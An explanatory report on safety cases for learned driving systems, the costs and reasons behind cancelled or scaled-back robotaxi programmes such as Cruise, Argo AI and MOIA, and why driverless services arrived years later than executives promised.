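# Safety cases and the cancellation of large machine-learning deployment programmes

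## What are a safety case and a deployment programme?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of oil platforms, railways and military equipment have written safety cases for decades, and developers of driverless cars have more recently begun writing them. Driverless cars contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. A deployment programme is the effort to bring such a system into regular service, with a budget, staff, equipment, permits and a plan for where and when the public will encounter it.

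Two programmes of the same kind can end up very differently. In December 2024 General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxi work of Cruise, its driverless-car business, after putting in more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Mathews (2024) in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*. That same month Waymo (2024), the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported more than 150,000 trips a week and over 4 million rides without a human driver in the year. At least some of these rides were paid, as Fortune (2024) described a commercial service that charged fares in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. By late 2026 Waymo was making over 500,000 paid driverless trips a week in 15 US cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Cruise had also run its cars in San Francisco. Saying that the technology was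 not ready is therefore too coarse an explanation for why a programme ends, since one company's system may be ready for a city where a rival's is not.

### Delay, pause, restriction and cancellation

A programme can fall short of its plan in several ways that news reports tend not to distinguish. In a delay, work continues but service begins later than the company announced. A pause is a temporary stop. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded streets. A restriction narrows the permitted use while the rest of the service continues. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several of them entered an active construction zone. The cars kept working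 as normal on California's surface streets, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. A cancellation ends the programme permanently.

These categories are easier to apply in hindsight. Cruise took its cars off the road in late 2023, and Mathews (2024) recalls that GM executives went on saying for more than a year that the cars would soon be back. A count of programmes in November 2024 would have listed Cruise as a pause. The Californian restriction also has no end date and lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the fault. A company can also restrict itself, as Waymo did when it limited freeway driving in its other markets while it looked into the problem.

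### Automated driving and its levels

The usual vocabulary for driverless cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document from an association of engineers. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather, light and geographical limits. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by who does what. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the driver watches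 the road. At Level 3, the system drives by itself, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, needs no such person inside its ODD because it can bring the car to a safe stop when something fails. A Level 5 system can do the same wherever a typically skilled human could drive. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as ADSs.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. The levels do not rank quality or safety, though people often read them that way. SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively verify a level and that the label implies no judgement about performance. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the description of Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather must handle much harder conditions. A level, or a claim that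 a car is safe, therefore means little without the ODD. The ODD may reflect commercial choices, such as where the revenue is, as well as what the technology can do.

### The argument and its parts

The definition of a safety case at the top of this section condenses the one in UL 4600, a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes the addition of driverless trucks to the standard. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which describes Waymo's own method, gives the full definition. It requires "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which together make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Because of that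 last condition, a case for carrying passengers through Phoenix does not cover carrying freight or driving in snow.

Even a safe system carries some risk. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that could lead to harm. Engineers call the risk that remains after the developer has taken safety measures the residual risk. For road vehicles, the usual standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable. That standard is too vague to test, so developers turn it into acceptance criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that the system must meet before anyone accepts the residual risk.

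The "system" in a safety case can include more than the car. Favarò and colleagues treat the whole ride-hailing service as the subject of Waymo's case, including dispatch, roadside help and the remote staff who advise a car that is stuck. A car that drives well can still be part of an unsafe service if nobody responds when it stops across a tram line.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The example below simplifies an argument about pedestrians from *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) and pairs it with the kind of evidence a developer might supply.

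- Claim: on city streets at 50 km/h, the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians.
- Narrower claim (an acceptance criterion): the car hits a pedestrian at more than 40 km/h no more than once in a billion hours of driving.
- Argument: a pedestrian appears in the road about once in 1,000 hours, so the criterion holds if at most one such encounter in a million ends in an impact that hard.
- Evidence: counts of how often pedestrians step into the road on the streets where the car will drive.
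- Evidence: braking trials and simulations that show what share of encounters end in an impact, and at what speed.

The one-in-a-million figure is 1,000 hours divided by a billion hours. Krook and colleagues set looser limits for gentler collisions. They allow an impact below 10 km/h once in 100,000 hours, or in one of every hundred encounters by the same division. They derived these limits from Swedish injury statistics and an estimate of how many hours people drive. They assumed the rate at which pedestrians appear, and a real safety case would need evidence for it.

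People who offer a stack of test reports as proof of safety leave out the middle line. Suppose the braking trials are flawless, but the route passes a school where children step into the road every ten hours. Encounters are then a hundred times as frequent, so a car that only just met the criterion now misses it by a factor of a hundred, even though the brakes and test results are the same. A reviewer finds that problem by reading the argument and could not find it from the trial data alone.

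### From oil platforms to cars

The method became established in Britain after a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people in July 1988. Offshore safety law at the time relied heavily on detailed rules about equipment, and government inspectors checked that operators followed them. In his 1990 report, Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified the major hazards of its own installation and had them under control. Regulations of 1992 made this compulsory. Operators of British nuclear plants and large chemical sites were already writing safety cases before the inquiry.

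Under detailed rules, the state lists the precautions and the operator complies, whereas a safety case regime requires the operator to work out what could go wrong and persuade someone else that it has dealt with it. This suits new technology, for which no regulator could yet write the list. But the party making the argument is also the one that wants permission to operate, and Favarò and colleagues concede that safety cases naturally tend towards confirmation bias.

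Railways and defence also adopted the approach. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) lists Britain's railway safety case regulations, its Defence Standard 00-55 and the industrial standard IEC 61508 as documents that centre on a safety case. The car industry adopted the idea through ISO 26262, a 2011 standard on faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 26262 defines a safety case more narrowly than UL 4600, which requires the developer to argue that the system is safe. Under ISO 26262, the developer argues that the safety requirements for a part are complete and that evidence from development shows the part meets them.

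### What learned components change

The difference between those two definitions matters once part of the system is learned. To argue that the requirements are complete, somebody must be able to write them down. Engineers can do this for a brake controller by specifying how much the car must slow, and within how many milliseconds, at a given pedal pressure. Nobody has written a comparable list for recognising a pedestrian, who may be pushing a bicycle, sitting in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a van. Developers train the component in large part because they lack such a list.

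The training data then takes the place of a specification, but less visibly. A network trained on few examples of people in wheelchairs may recognise them badly, and an engineer can't find the omission by reading the code. The developer has to look for it in the data, or in test results broken down finely enough to show it.

Conventional safety analysis examines how each part of a design could fail, such as a sensor dying, a wire coming loose or a program dividing by zero. A learned component can fail even when every part works, for example on an image that looks ordinary to a human. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the probabilistic behaviour of learned algorithms. It judges two existing standards insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation: ISO 26262 and its companion ISO 21448, which covers functions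 that fall short without any fault.

More testing helps only up to a point. Krook and colleagues observe that tests cannot cover every possible behaviour of a system, because the set is typically infinite, and they give an example of an error that tests easily miss. A car that drives too fast past someone standing near the kerb has made an error, but a collision happens only if the person steps out, so nearly every test run with that error ends without one. They propose mathematical proof, which covers every behaviour of a model of the system. The proof applies to the real system only if the real components behave as the model assumes, which is hard to establish for a trained perception component.

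Retraining also makes a safety case harder to maintain. Cars driving in public keep encountering situations that the developer has not mastered, and CBS News lists construction zones, flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut among Waymo's. Software made entirely of written rules could have failed in the same situations, but the repair would be different. An engineer can usually trace which other functions depend on a new rule, whereas retraining a network on more pictures of construction zones changes numerical values throughout it, including values that help it recognise pedestrians. The evidence in the safety case then describes the previous version, and someone has to argue how much of it still applies. Cieslik and colleagues sensibly want the safety case to be a "living document" that evolves with the product, but a developer that retrains often has to remake part of the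 argument each time.

A good safety case would not have guaranteed Cruise's survival, since GM attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. California called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard despite the company's growth. Why programmes stop is therefore a separate question from what would justify starting service. Programmes may stop as much because of money, public trust or a regulator's patience as because of how the system drives. The second question is what argument and evidence should be enough to let a particular version of a system carry the public in a particular place.

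## Which driverless-vehicle programmes were cancelled or cut back, and what did they cost?

Between 2020 and 2024 the backers of five large American driverless-vehicle programmes sold, closed or shelved them. Uber gave up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, a developer in Pittsburgh. Waymo shelved its trucking business, Apple dropped a car it had never announced, and GM ended Cruise's robotaxi work. In 2026 Volkswagen left an automated-driving project with Bosch, the German parts maker, and failed to find investors for MOIA, its robotaxi subsidiary. MOIA is still running, but its future is in doubt.

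| Programme | Sponsor | Start | End | Money | Stated reason | What became of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technologies Group | Uber, with Toyota, Denso and SoftBank | 2015 | Sold, December 2020 | No published total; $457 million in 2018, including related projects | Focus on rides and delivery, and on reaching profit | Aurora, another developer, took over the staff and software |
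| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | 2016 | Closed, October 2022 | Ford wrote off $2.7 billion; Volkswagen's 2020 deal was worth $2.6 billion | Profit too distant, and billions more to spend | Both sponsors hired engineers; Ford moved its own to driver assistance |
| Trucking | Waymo | 2017 | Shelved, July 2023 | No separate figure | Focus on ride-hailing | The robotaxis use the same driving software |
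| Car project | Apple | 2014 | Cancelled, February 2024 | More than $10 billion (press estimate) | None in public | Many staff moved to other AI work |
| Cruise robotaxis | GM | 2016 | Cancelled, December 2024 | More than $10 billion | Time and resources to expand; competition; not GM's core business | GM merged the technical teams with its own, to work on personal cars |
| Automated-driving alliance | Volkswagen and Bosch | 2022 | Ended, June 2026 | About €1.5 billion from Volkswagen (press report) | Behind competitors (press report) | Volkswagen plans to combine it with software from Wayve, a British start-up |
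| MOIA | Volkswagen | 2016 | Still running | About €2 billion (press report) | None; Volkswagen is weighing a sale or closure (press report) | Vans carry passengers with an operator on board |

The figures in the money column can't be meaningfully added together, because the companies disclosed different things. Ford's $2.7 billion is an impairment, an accounting entry that lowers the recorded value of something the company has already paid for. Ford spent the cash in earlier years, so adding the write-off to the investment would count the same money twice. Volkswagen's $2.6 billion consisted of $1 billion in cash and a Munich subsidiary that the partners valued at $1.6 billion. When Argo closed, Volkswagen would not say how much it had invested, according to Fortune (2022). Waymo described its trucking decision as a change of timetable, but it also stopped most of its technical work on trucks.

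### Why the money runs out

Developers of driverless cars pay for engineers, test vehicles, maps and simulation years before they sell a ride, and these costs hardly change with the number of passengers. If the costs are F dollars a year and each ride earns m dollars after charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance and remote support, the service breaks even at F/m rides a year. With made-up figures of $1 billion for F and $5 for m, it would need 200 million rides a year, or about 3.8 million a week. Waymo's half a million paid rides a week in late 2026 would be about an eighth of that number.

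Cruise was far from covering its costs when GM withdrew. GM was spending about $2 billion a year on the business. Waymo, Cruise's strongest rival, was then providing 150,000 trips a week, which at an assumed fare of $20 would have brought in about $156 million a year. The same revenue would have covered less than a tenth of Cruise's budget, even before the cost of charging and cleaning the cars.

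Expansion eventually spreads the fixed costs over more rides, but it needs more money first. Each new city requires vehicles, depots, mechanics and people to help cars that get stuck. Until the developer can remove the human operator, each car also carries a paid employee, so the service has a taxi's wage bill on top of the cost of the sensors and computers. Mathews reports that GM expected to save $1 billion a year, or about half of what it was spending, by ending the robotaxi work. GM would spend the rest on automated features for the cars it sells to private buyers, who pay for the hardware themselves.

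May Mobility, an American developer, has tried to avoid part of this burden. It supplies the driving system while other companies run and maintain the vehicles, according to ecomento's *May Mobility plant mehr als 10.000 autonome Robotaxis bis 2031* (2026). It also wants to cut total costs by more than half compared with its previous generation of vehicles. Somebody still has to buy the fleet, though, and a fleet operator will want to know how many years the vehicles and software will last.

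Sharing development costs between companies creates a different weakness, because each partner's plan depends on the others staying. Ford and Volkswagen each had a large stake in Argo. To keep Argo going after Ford decided to leave, Volkswagen would have had to provide the missing money or find another investor, and it did neither. Fortune reported at the time that Volkswagen was keeping its plan for a robotaxi service in Hamburg and had said it would work with another partner. That partner was Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems.

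Parent companies also have other uses for their cash, which makes them less likely to fund a programme whose profits aren't expected until the next decade. In November 2023, about a year before it gave up on Cruise, GM announced that it would buy back $10 billion of its own shares, roughly as much as it spent on Cruise in eight years. GM could therefore have paid for more development, but its directors judged that shareholders would do better if it didn't.

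### Volkswagen in 2026

Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, and Bosch set up their alliance in 2022 to develop driver assistance and automated driving for all of the group's brands. Just Auto, citing the German newspaper *Bild*, reports that Volkswagen invested about €1.5 billion ($1.71 billion) and that the project had more than 1,000 specialists. Carscoops' *VW May Kill Its Biggest Self-Driving Project After Sinking In $1.7 Billion* said that Volkswagen might end the project. Soon afterwards, on 1 July, Rhein-Zeitung's *VW und Bosch beenden Allianz beim automatisierten Fahren* (2026) reported that the two companies had ended it.

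According to *Bild*, internal assessments had found the technology less advanced than planned, and Volkswagen considered itself behind its rivals in "Level 2++" driving, an industry label for hands-free driving in cities that is not part of SAE International's taxonomy. The driver remains responsible throughout, so the reported shortfall was in driver assistance and is weak evidence of whether Volkswagen could run a robotaxi.

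Volkswagen may not lose the whole €1.5 billion if it works with Wayve, because Cariad would fit Wayve's software into the chips, sensors and code it had developed with Bosch. *Volkswagen kooperiert mit Wayve statt Nvidia*, a Mittelstand-Nachrichten article that relays insiders' accounts from *Der Spiegel*, reports that Volkswagen preferred Wayve after an August test drive in a southern German city. The American chip company Nvidia and about a dozen other suppliers also competed. Nvidia would have supplied a complete system, which one manager said would have left 1,000 people at Cariad without work. Jobs and past spending may therefore have influenced the choice, along with the results of the drive. *Bild* had reported a target of the end of September for the contract, but it still had to be negotiated in October.

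MOIA is still adding test sites while its parent, Volkswagen Group, looks for a way to share the cost. In July 2026 MOIA began free rides in Hamburg in electric ID. Buzz vans with safety operators on board (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). According to MOIA (2026), the German transport ministry funds the pilot project that includes these rides. In September MOIA started carrying passengers on three set routes in Lake Nona, Florida. Buzzarena's *Face à des ventes qui s'écroulent, Volkswagen change de stratégie* calls the van fully autonomous but notes that a human operator rides along to take the wheel. Volkswagen Group has announced more than 100 test vehicles for Los Angeles, again with operators, and rides on Uber's platform in late 2026. MOIA hopes to obtain European type approval, an authority's advance approval of the design,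 by 2027.

The search for money began before any of these passenger tests. In July 2025 electrive's *VW could sell parts of its robotaxi unit* reported that Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, wanted a strategic partner and perhaps financial investors, but wanted to keep control. By September 2026 Uber and Lyft had both withdrawn from talks, according to ClubAlfa's *MOIA cerca ancora fondi, Uber e Lyft scappano*, an Italian summary of reporting by *Manager Magazin*. The parties had not agreed whether payment would be per kilometre or per vehicle, which model to use, or how long the deal should last.

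They also disagreed about Volkswagen's past spending. Volkswagen had already put about two billion, presumably euros, into MOIA, and it reportedly wanted the new investor to make up for that sum gradually before it would contribute any more itself. A new investor has little reason to accept such terms, because it cares about how much the business still needs and how much it might earn. MOIA reportedly estimates in internal documents that it still needs a billion or more and expects attractive returns only from the 2030s.

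Uber remained interested in driverless cars. It has agreed to invest $1.25 billion in Rivian by 2031 and an initial $300 million in Lucid, both American carmakers, according to heise online's *VW subsidiary Moia and Uber are testing autonomous ID. Buzz*. The Rivian money depends on Rivian meeting agreed requirements for automated driving, so Uber can stop paying if the technology falls short. Volkswagen's terms would have given Uber less protection. Uber is still MOIA's partner for the Los Angeles service, which suggests that it objected more to owning part of the company than to carrying passengers in its vans.

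ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Volkswagen alle prese con una probabile pesante liquidazione* reports that Volkswagen will decide by the end of 2026 whether to sell or liquidate MOIA. The article summarises a *WirtschaftsWoche* article about an internal strategy paper. MOIA's managers have also asked the German state for money. These reports are second-hand and rest on leaks, so they are weaker evidence than GM's announcement about Cruise. On 19 November, ecomento still described MOIA as developing its robotaxi with Mobileye.

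Closure would reportedly bring a write-down of one billion, about the same as the minimum further investment. The write-down would record the loss of money Volkswagen has already spent, whereas continuing would require new cash. Closure would also have cash costs, such as severance pay and cancelled contracts, but the reports do not include a figure for them.

Volkswagen has little cash for new investment. Its core brand lost hundreds of millions of euros in the third quarter of 2026, and the company is reviewing every investment, according to Deutschlandfunk's *VW stoppt geplante Modernisierung der Autoproduktion in Wolfsburg* (2026). In November it dropped its plan to modernise car production at its main factory in Wolfsburg. If even that factory can lose planned investment, it will be hard to justify funding a robotaxi business that might become profitable in the 2030s.

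### Stated reasons and the order of events

None of the sponsors publicly named safety as its reason for stopping, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that safety played no part. A developer that cannot yet show that its cars are safe without a driver has to keep operators on board, keep testing and wait longer for fares to cover its costs. A sponsor that says a programme needs billions more may therefore be describing the expense of not yet being able to show that the cars are safe.

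GM took Cruise's fleet off the road in late 2023, after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian and regulators accused the company of withholding details. Cruise spent 2024 rebuilding its operations and testing again in Houston and other cities, while Waymo expanded. When GM stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024, it cited the expense of expansion and growing competition. Both reasons were accurate, but expansion had also been expensive in 2022, when GM was still paying for it. The lost year left Cruise facing stronger competition and delayed any profit. Nobody outside GM can say whether it would have kept paying without the crash, and its directors may not know either.

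Uber appears to have sold its self-driving unit, ATG, more for financial reasons than because of safety. ATG raised $1 billion from Toyota, Denso and SoftBank in April 2019, thirteen months after one of its test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, so the crash had not deterred every investor. In 2020 the pandemic cut demand for rides, and Uber laid off about a quarter of its staff and promised shareholders a profit. It sold ATG to Aurora that December and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal, which suggests that it mainly wanted to be rid of ATG's future costs. The crash may have raised those costs by slowing the work, but the sale does not show by how much.

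Technical difficulty and cost are hardest to tell apart at Argo, because easier engineering would have needed less money. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that the work would need billions more. Doug Field, the head of product development, called a robotaxi for dense cities "harder than putting a man on the moon". Ford moved towards driver assistance, as GM did two years later. Volkswagen also left Argo but kept its plan for robotaxis in Hamburg.

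Waymo said it shelved its trucks to concentrate on ride-hailing, and the rapid growth of its passenger service afterwards fits that explanation. Apple never publicly explained its decision and had no paying passengers, so outsiders have very little evidence to test any theory about it.

Volkswagen reportedly ended its alliance with Bosch for technical reasons, and the order of events broadly supports this, because Volkswagen then looked for better software. The August test drive came after the decision, so Volkswagen cannot have based the decision on it. The company must have relied on its own earlier assessments, which it has not published.

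Volkswagen was already looking for investors in MOIA a year before the Hamburg passenger tests, so disappointing results there cannot explain why the search began, though they may help to explain why it failed. *WirtschaftsWoche*'s internal sources complained that the vans did not drive smoothly enough. Herger (2026), in *Is MOIA Being Shut Down?*, adds that MOIA does not own its driving system, so Mobileye sets the pace of improvement, and that MOIA's target of driverless trips by the end of 2026 was unrealistic. He also blames Volkswagen's frequent changes of chief executive, since each new one can cut spending that would only benefit a successor. These are a blogger's opinions, but the point about ownership is sound, because an investor in MOIA would be paying for a business whose most important part belongs to another company.

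### Who carried on, and with what money

Waymo has spent about $27 billion in fifteen years, according to the *WirtschaftsWoche* article that ClubAlfa summarises. That averages $1.8 billion a year, close to what GM was spending on Cruise at the end, though the comparison is rough because Waymo's spending changed over time. GM stopped after eight years, and the largest difference between the two budgets may be how long each parent company was prepared to wait. Waymo also raised outside money. In October 2024, less than two months before GM stopped funding Cruise, it announced a $5.6 billion round led by Alphabet, with other investors taking part. Investors were therefore still funding robotaxis when Cruise ended, but their money was going to the leading company.

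A wealthy parent company does not guarantee that a programme will survive. Apple dropped its car project even though it could have paid for it many times over. Amazon still owns Zoox, which builds its own robotaxis. Aurora kept working with the people and software it had acquired from Uber and began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, so part of what Uber had paid for was eventually used on the road in Aurora's trucks.

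May Mobility has continued on a much smaller scale. By its own count, it has completed more than 600,000 commercial rides over about 1.77 million kilometres, and it has run vehicles without a safety driver at three sites. Its plan to put more than 10,000 ID. Buzz vans into service by the end of 2031 is a target, not a confirmed order. Volkswagen would supply the vans, which would use May Mobility's driving system instead of the Mobileye technology that MOIA uses. If the plan works, Volkswagen would sell vehicles for use as robotaxis without paying to develop their driving system, whatever it decides about MOIA.

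## Why did driverless vehicles arrive years later than promised?

While their companies were spending this money, executives were announcing dates for self-driving cars. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviewed twenty predictions about these cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due, and he judged that none had come true. Brooks has worked in robotics and AI for about fifty years and doubted those dates at the time, so he is not a neutral judge, but the outcomes of the best-known promises support his conclusion.

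| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume Level 4 cars in commercial ride-hailing in 2021 | No such service; Ford stopped funding Argo AI in 2022 |
| GM, November 2017 | Driverless taxis "at scale" in several dense cities in 2019 | Cruise opened a driverless service in San Francisco in 2022; GM suspended it in late 2023 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, for a potential million trips a day | 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025; a little over 70,000 paid trips a day in late 2026 |
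| Waymo, May 2018 | Up to 62,000 more Chrysler minivans, starting in late 2018 | About 4,000 cars of all models in late 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 30 cars in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

Ford made its promise in a press release that Electrek (2016) reprinted, and GM made its own at an investor presentation that The Business Journal (2017) covered. Waymo's figures come from its suppliers' announcements, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) and Stellantis' *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018). Both figures are preceded by "up to", so they are limits on orders and did not commit Waymo to a fleet of that size. Together they allow for 82,000 vehicles. In *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, Ramirez counted 4,000 cars in October 2026, less than 5% of that total.

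Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a million robotaxis "next year for sure" in a speech quoted in Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He was still missing his own dates six years later. In October 2025 he said the Austin service would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but by November he was talking of doubling the fleet to about 60. He also wanted the service to be in six more cities by the end of that year, but Brooks found it in none of them.

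### What counts as arriving

Whether a company missed its date depends on which of four things it had promised. A demonstration requires one car to drive well for a day. A service with a safety driver carries the public, with an employee on board to correct the car's mistakes. A driverless service has nobody on board who can take over. A service at scale has enough cars for people to rely on it as they would on taxis.

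Waymo took years to go from driverless testing to a public driverless service. By March 2018 it had cars on public roads with nobody in the front seat. It opened a service around Phoenix that December with safety drivers, and began offering driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020. Its fleet grew later, and unevenly across cities. Brooks cites an August 2025 estimate of 800 Waymo cars in San Francisco and 36 in Atlanta. Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Ford, GM and Tesla had all promised large fleets from the start, so even an on-time launch as small as the one in Phoenix would have missed their targets.

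Brooks sets a stricter test, under which a service is not driverless if remote staff help the cars out of trouble. People believe this happens every few miles, though the companies publish no rate. Under SAE International's more lenient taxonomy, a car that receives advice and then drives itself is still performing the whole driving task. Waymo met that standard in 2020, but no company has yet met Brooks's. His objection is stronger as a point about cost, since a company that needs many remote helpers saves less by removing the driver.

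### Rare situations

Most driving is routine, and a test fleet meets thousands of green lights and lane changes in its first weeks. The difficulty comes from situations that are each very unusual but so numerous that a car keeps meeting one. Brooks describes an example outside his house. A truck was unloading on his steep street, with a nine-foot load sticking out beyond its side, when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. Brooks stopped the car each time by walking straight at it. An engineer would be unlikely to anticipate that situation, and a fleet might drive millions of miles before meeting another like it.

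*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) examines how much a program improves when its engineers can repair only the faults they have seen, and derives an upper limit on its failure rate. The theory is about software in general, but it applies naturally to miles driven.

Suppose the software starts with N faults. One of them causes failures at random, on average λ times per mile, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after t miles is e^(−λt), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore:

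λ × e^(−λt)

A frequent fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly found it, and a very rare one contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst fault lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt) × e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t, so the worst fault is one that strikes about once in the distance driven so far. Putting λ = 1/t back into the expression gives 1/(e × t). No single fault can contribute more than that, whatever its true rate, so all N together contribute at most:

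N / (e × t)

With 1,000 faults, this limit is about one failure per 2,700 miles after 1 million miles of driving, and about one per 270,000 miles after 100 million. It falls in proportion to the distance driven. Waymo had driven 6 million miles on public roads when it made the minivan deal in 2018. If its software had started with 1,000 faults, the limit would have guaranteed an average of only about 16,000 miles between failures. A failure here means any wrong behaviour, and most would injure nobody.

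The true failure rate can be lower than the limit. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider faults spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, with as many that cause a failure once in 1,000 to 10,000 miles as once in 10,000 to 100,000. If 1,000 faults cover five such ranges, the car would go about 11,500 miles between failures after its first million, roughly four times the worst-case distance. Doubling the miles driven still only halves the failure rate, though, as long as faults remain across the range. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they used a different spread, suggested by earlier research, and obtained a less pessimistic limit.

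This arithmetic makes early progress a poor guide to later progress. A fleet that drives a million miles every year doubles its guaranteed distance between failures in the second year, but improves it by only 11% in the tenth. In 2017, after what GM described as 18 months of exponential improvement, its president, Dan Ammann, told investors that the company would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on the current rate of change", according to SupplyChainBrain. If GM's progress followed a similar curve, it could have kept up that rate only by repeatedly multiplying its total mileage.

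Developers can add simulated miles, and Waymo already had billions of them in 2018. Simulated driving is useful for repeating a known situation with small changes. It is much less likely to produce a situation nobody has thought of, such as a pallet hanging off a truck on a steep street.

### When the assumptions fail

The limit assumes perfect repair at the first failure, no new faults, and unchanged driving conditions. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens when each assumption fails. If engineers need to see a fault cause d failures before they can correct it, the limit is d times as high. Waymo has had trouble of this kind with construction zones. Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* reports that the company recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because they might drive into closed lanes at highway speed, and that more of its cars entered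 construction zones before California's freeway ban in November. That month federal investigators also began examining a software fix meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses, though they have not yet said whether it failed.

When a system enters a new area of use, where it has no operating experience, its failure rate jumps and then comes down again. Repeated changes in conditions therefore produce a saw-tooth pattern. Bishop and Bloomfield found something similar in records of the Tropico-R telephone exchange. Its reliability fell after long use, apparently because engineers were installing it at new sites with different equipment and callers. A robotaxi company also puts its system into new conditions whenever it opens in another city or starts using freeways.

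Expanding a fleet can change the conditions it operates under. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. This had worked in smaller outages, but this time the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. More driving with a small fleet on normal days would not have exposed the problem.

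In the model, one bad repair does little lasting harm, because engineers eventually find the new fault too. Retraining can do more lasting harm because it changes the whole network. In the extreme case, where every version had 1,000 entirely new faults, only the miles driven since the latest release would count towards reliability. A fleet that drove 10 million miles between releases would never be guaranteed more than about 27,000 miles between failures, however many years it ran. Developers guard against this by testing each new version in situations that earlier versions handled well, which preserves much of the earlier improvement. Retraining can also work better than the model assumes, since examples of one overhanging load may help a car handle others it has never encountered.

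The number of faults, N, is harder to estimate. Engineers can estimate it for ordinary software from the software's size and history, but there is no agreed way to count the faults in a trained network. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and repair never improve the failure rate. Waymo's progress rules out that case for its cars, but isn't enough to determine N. The formula therefore helps to explain why the later improvements took so long, but a company could not have used it to calculate a launch date.

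### Other explanations

Demonstrations made the technology look closer to ready than it was. A car that fails once in 2,700 miles will complete a 20-mile ride without a failure more than 99 times in 100, and so will a car that is a hundred times better. A passenger cannot tell them apart, and an easy route hides the difference further. This helps to explain why journalists and investors believed the promised dates, but it is a less convincing explanation for the developers, who had records from all their test cars.

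Optimistic planning better explains the developers' missed dates. GM relied partly on its ability to mass-produce the cars at a factory near Detroit. Carmakers know how to schedule factory production, but they had no finished driverless service from which to estimate how long the software would take. GM also attached a condition that headlines tended to omit. Fortune (2017) reported that Ammann called safety the "deciding factor" in when to take the driver out. Missing the 2019 date was therefore consistent with what he had said, and launching on time with an unready car would have been worse.

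Companies also had reasons to promise an early date. GM expected a driverless car to earn several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with an average of about $30,000 for its ordinary vehicles, according to The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). Its finance chief told investors that the new business could outgrow the existing one, and the company stressed the advantage of being first (The Press Democrat's *GM to launch self-driving vehicles in big US cities in 2019*). GM's 2019 target was two years ahead of Ford's. Tesla stood to gain immediately. Musk said owners could earn money by sending their cars out as taxis, with Tesla taking 25 to 30% of the revenue (CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*). Brooks says this prospect persuaded many buyers to pay for the software in advance.

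These incentives probably led executives to promise earlier dates and sound more confident in public, but they don't show that the executives were insincere. GM kept funding Cruise for seven years after its announcement, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had never believed in the business.

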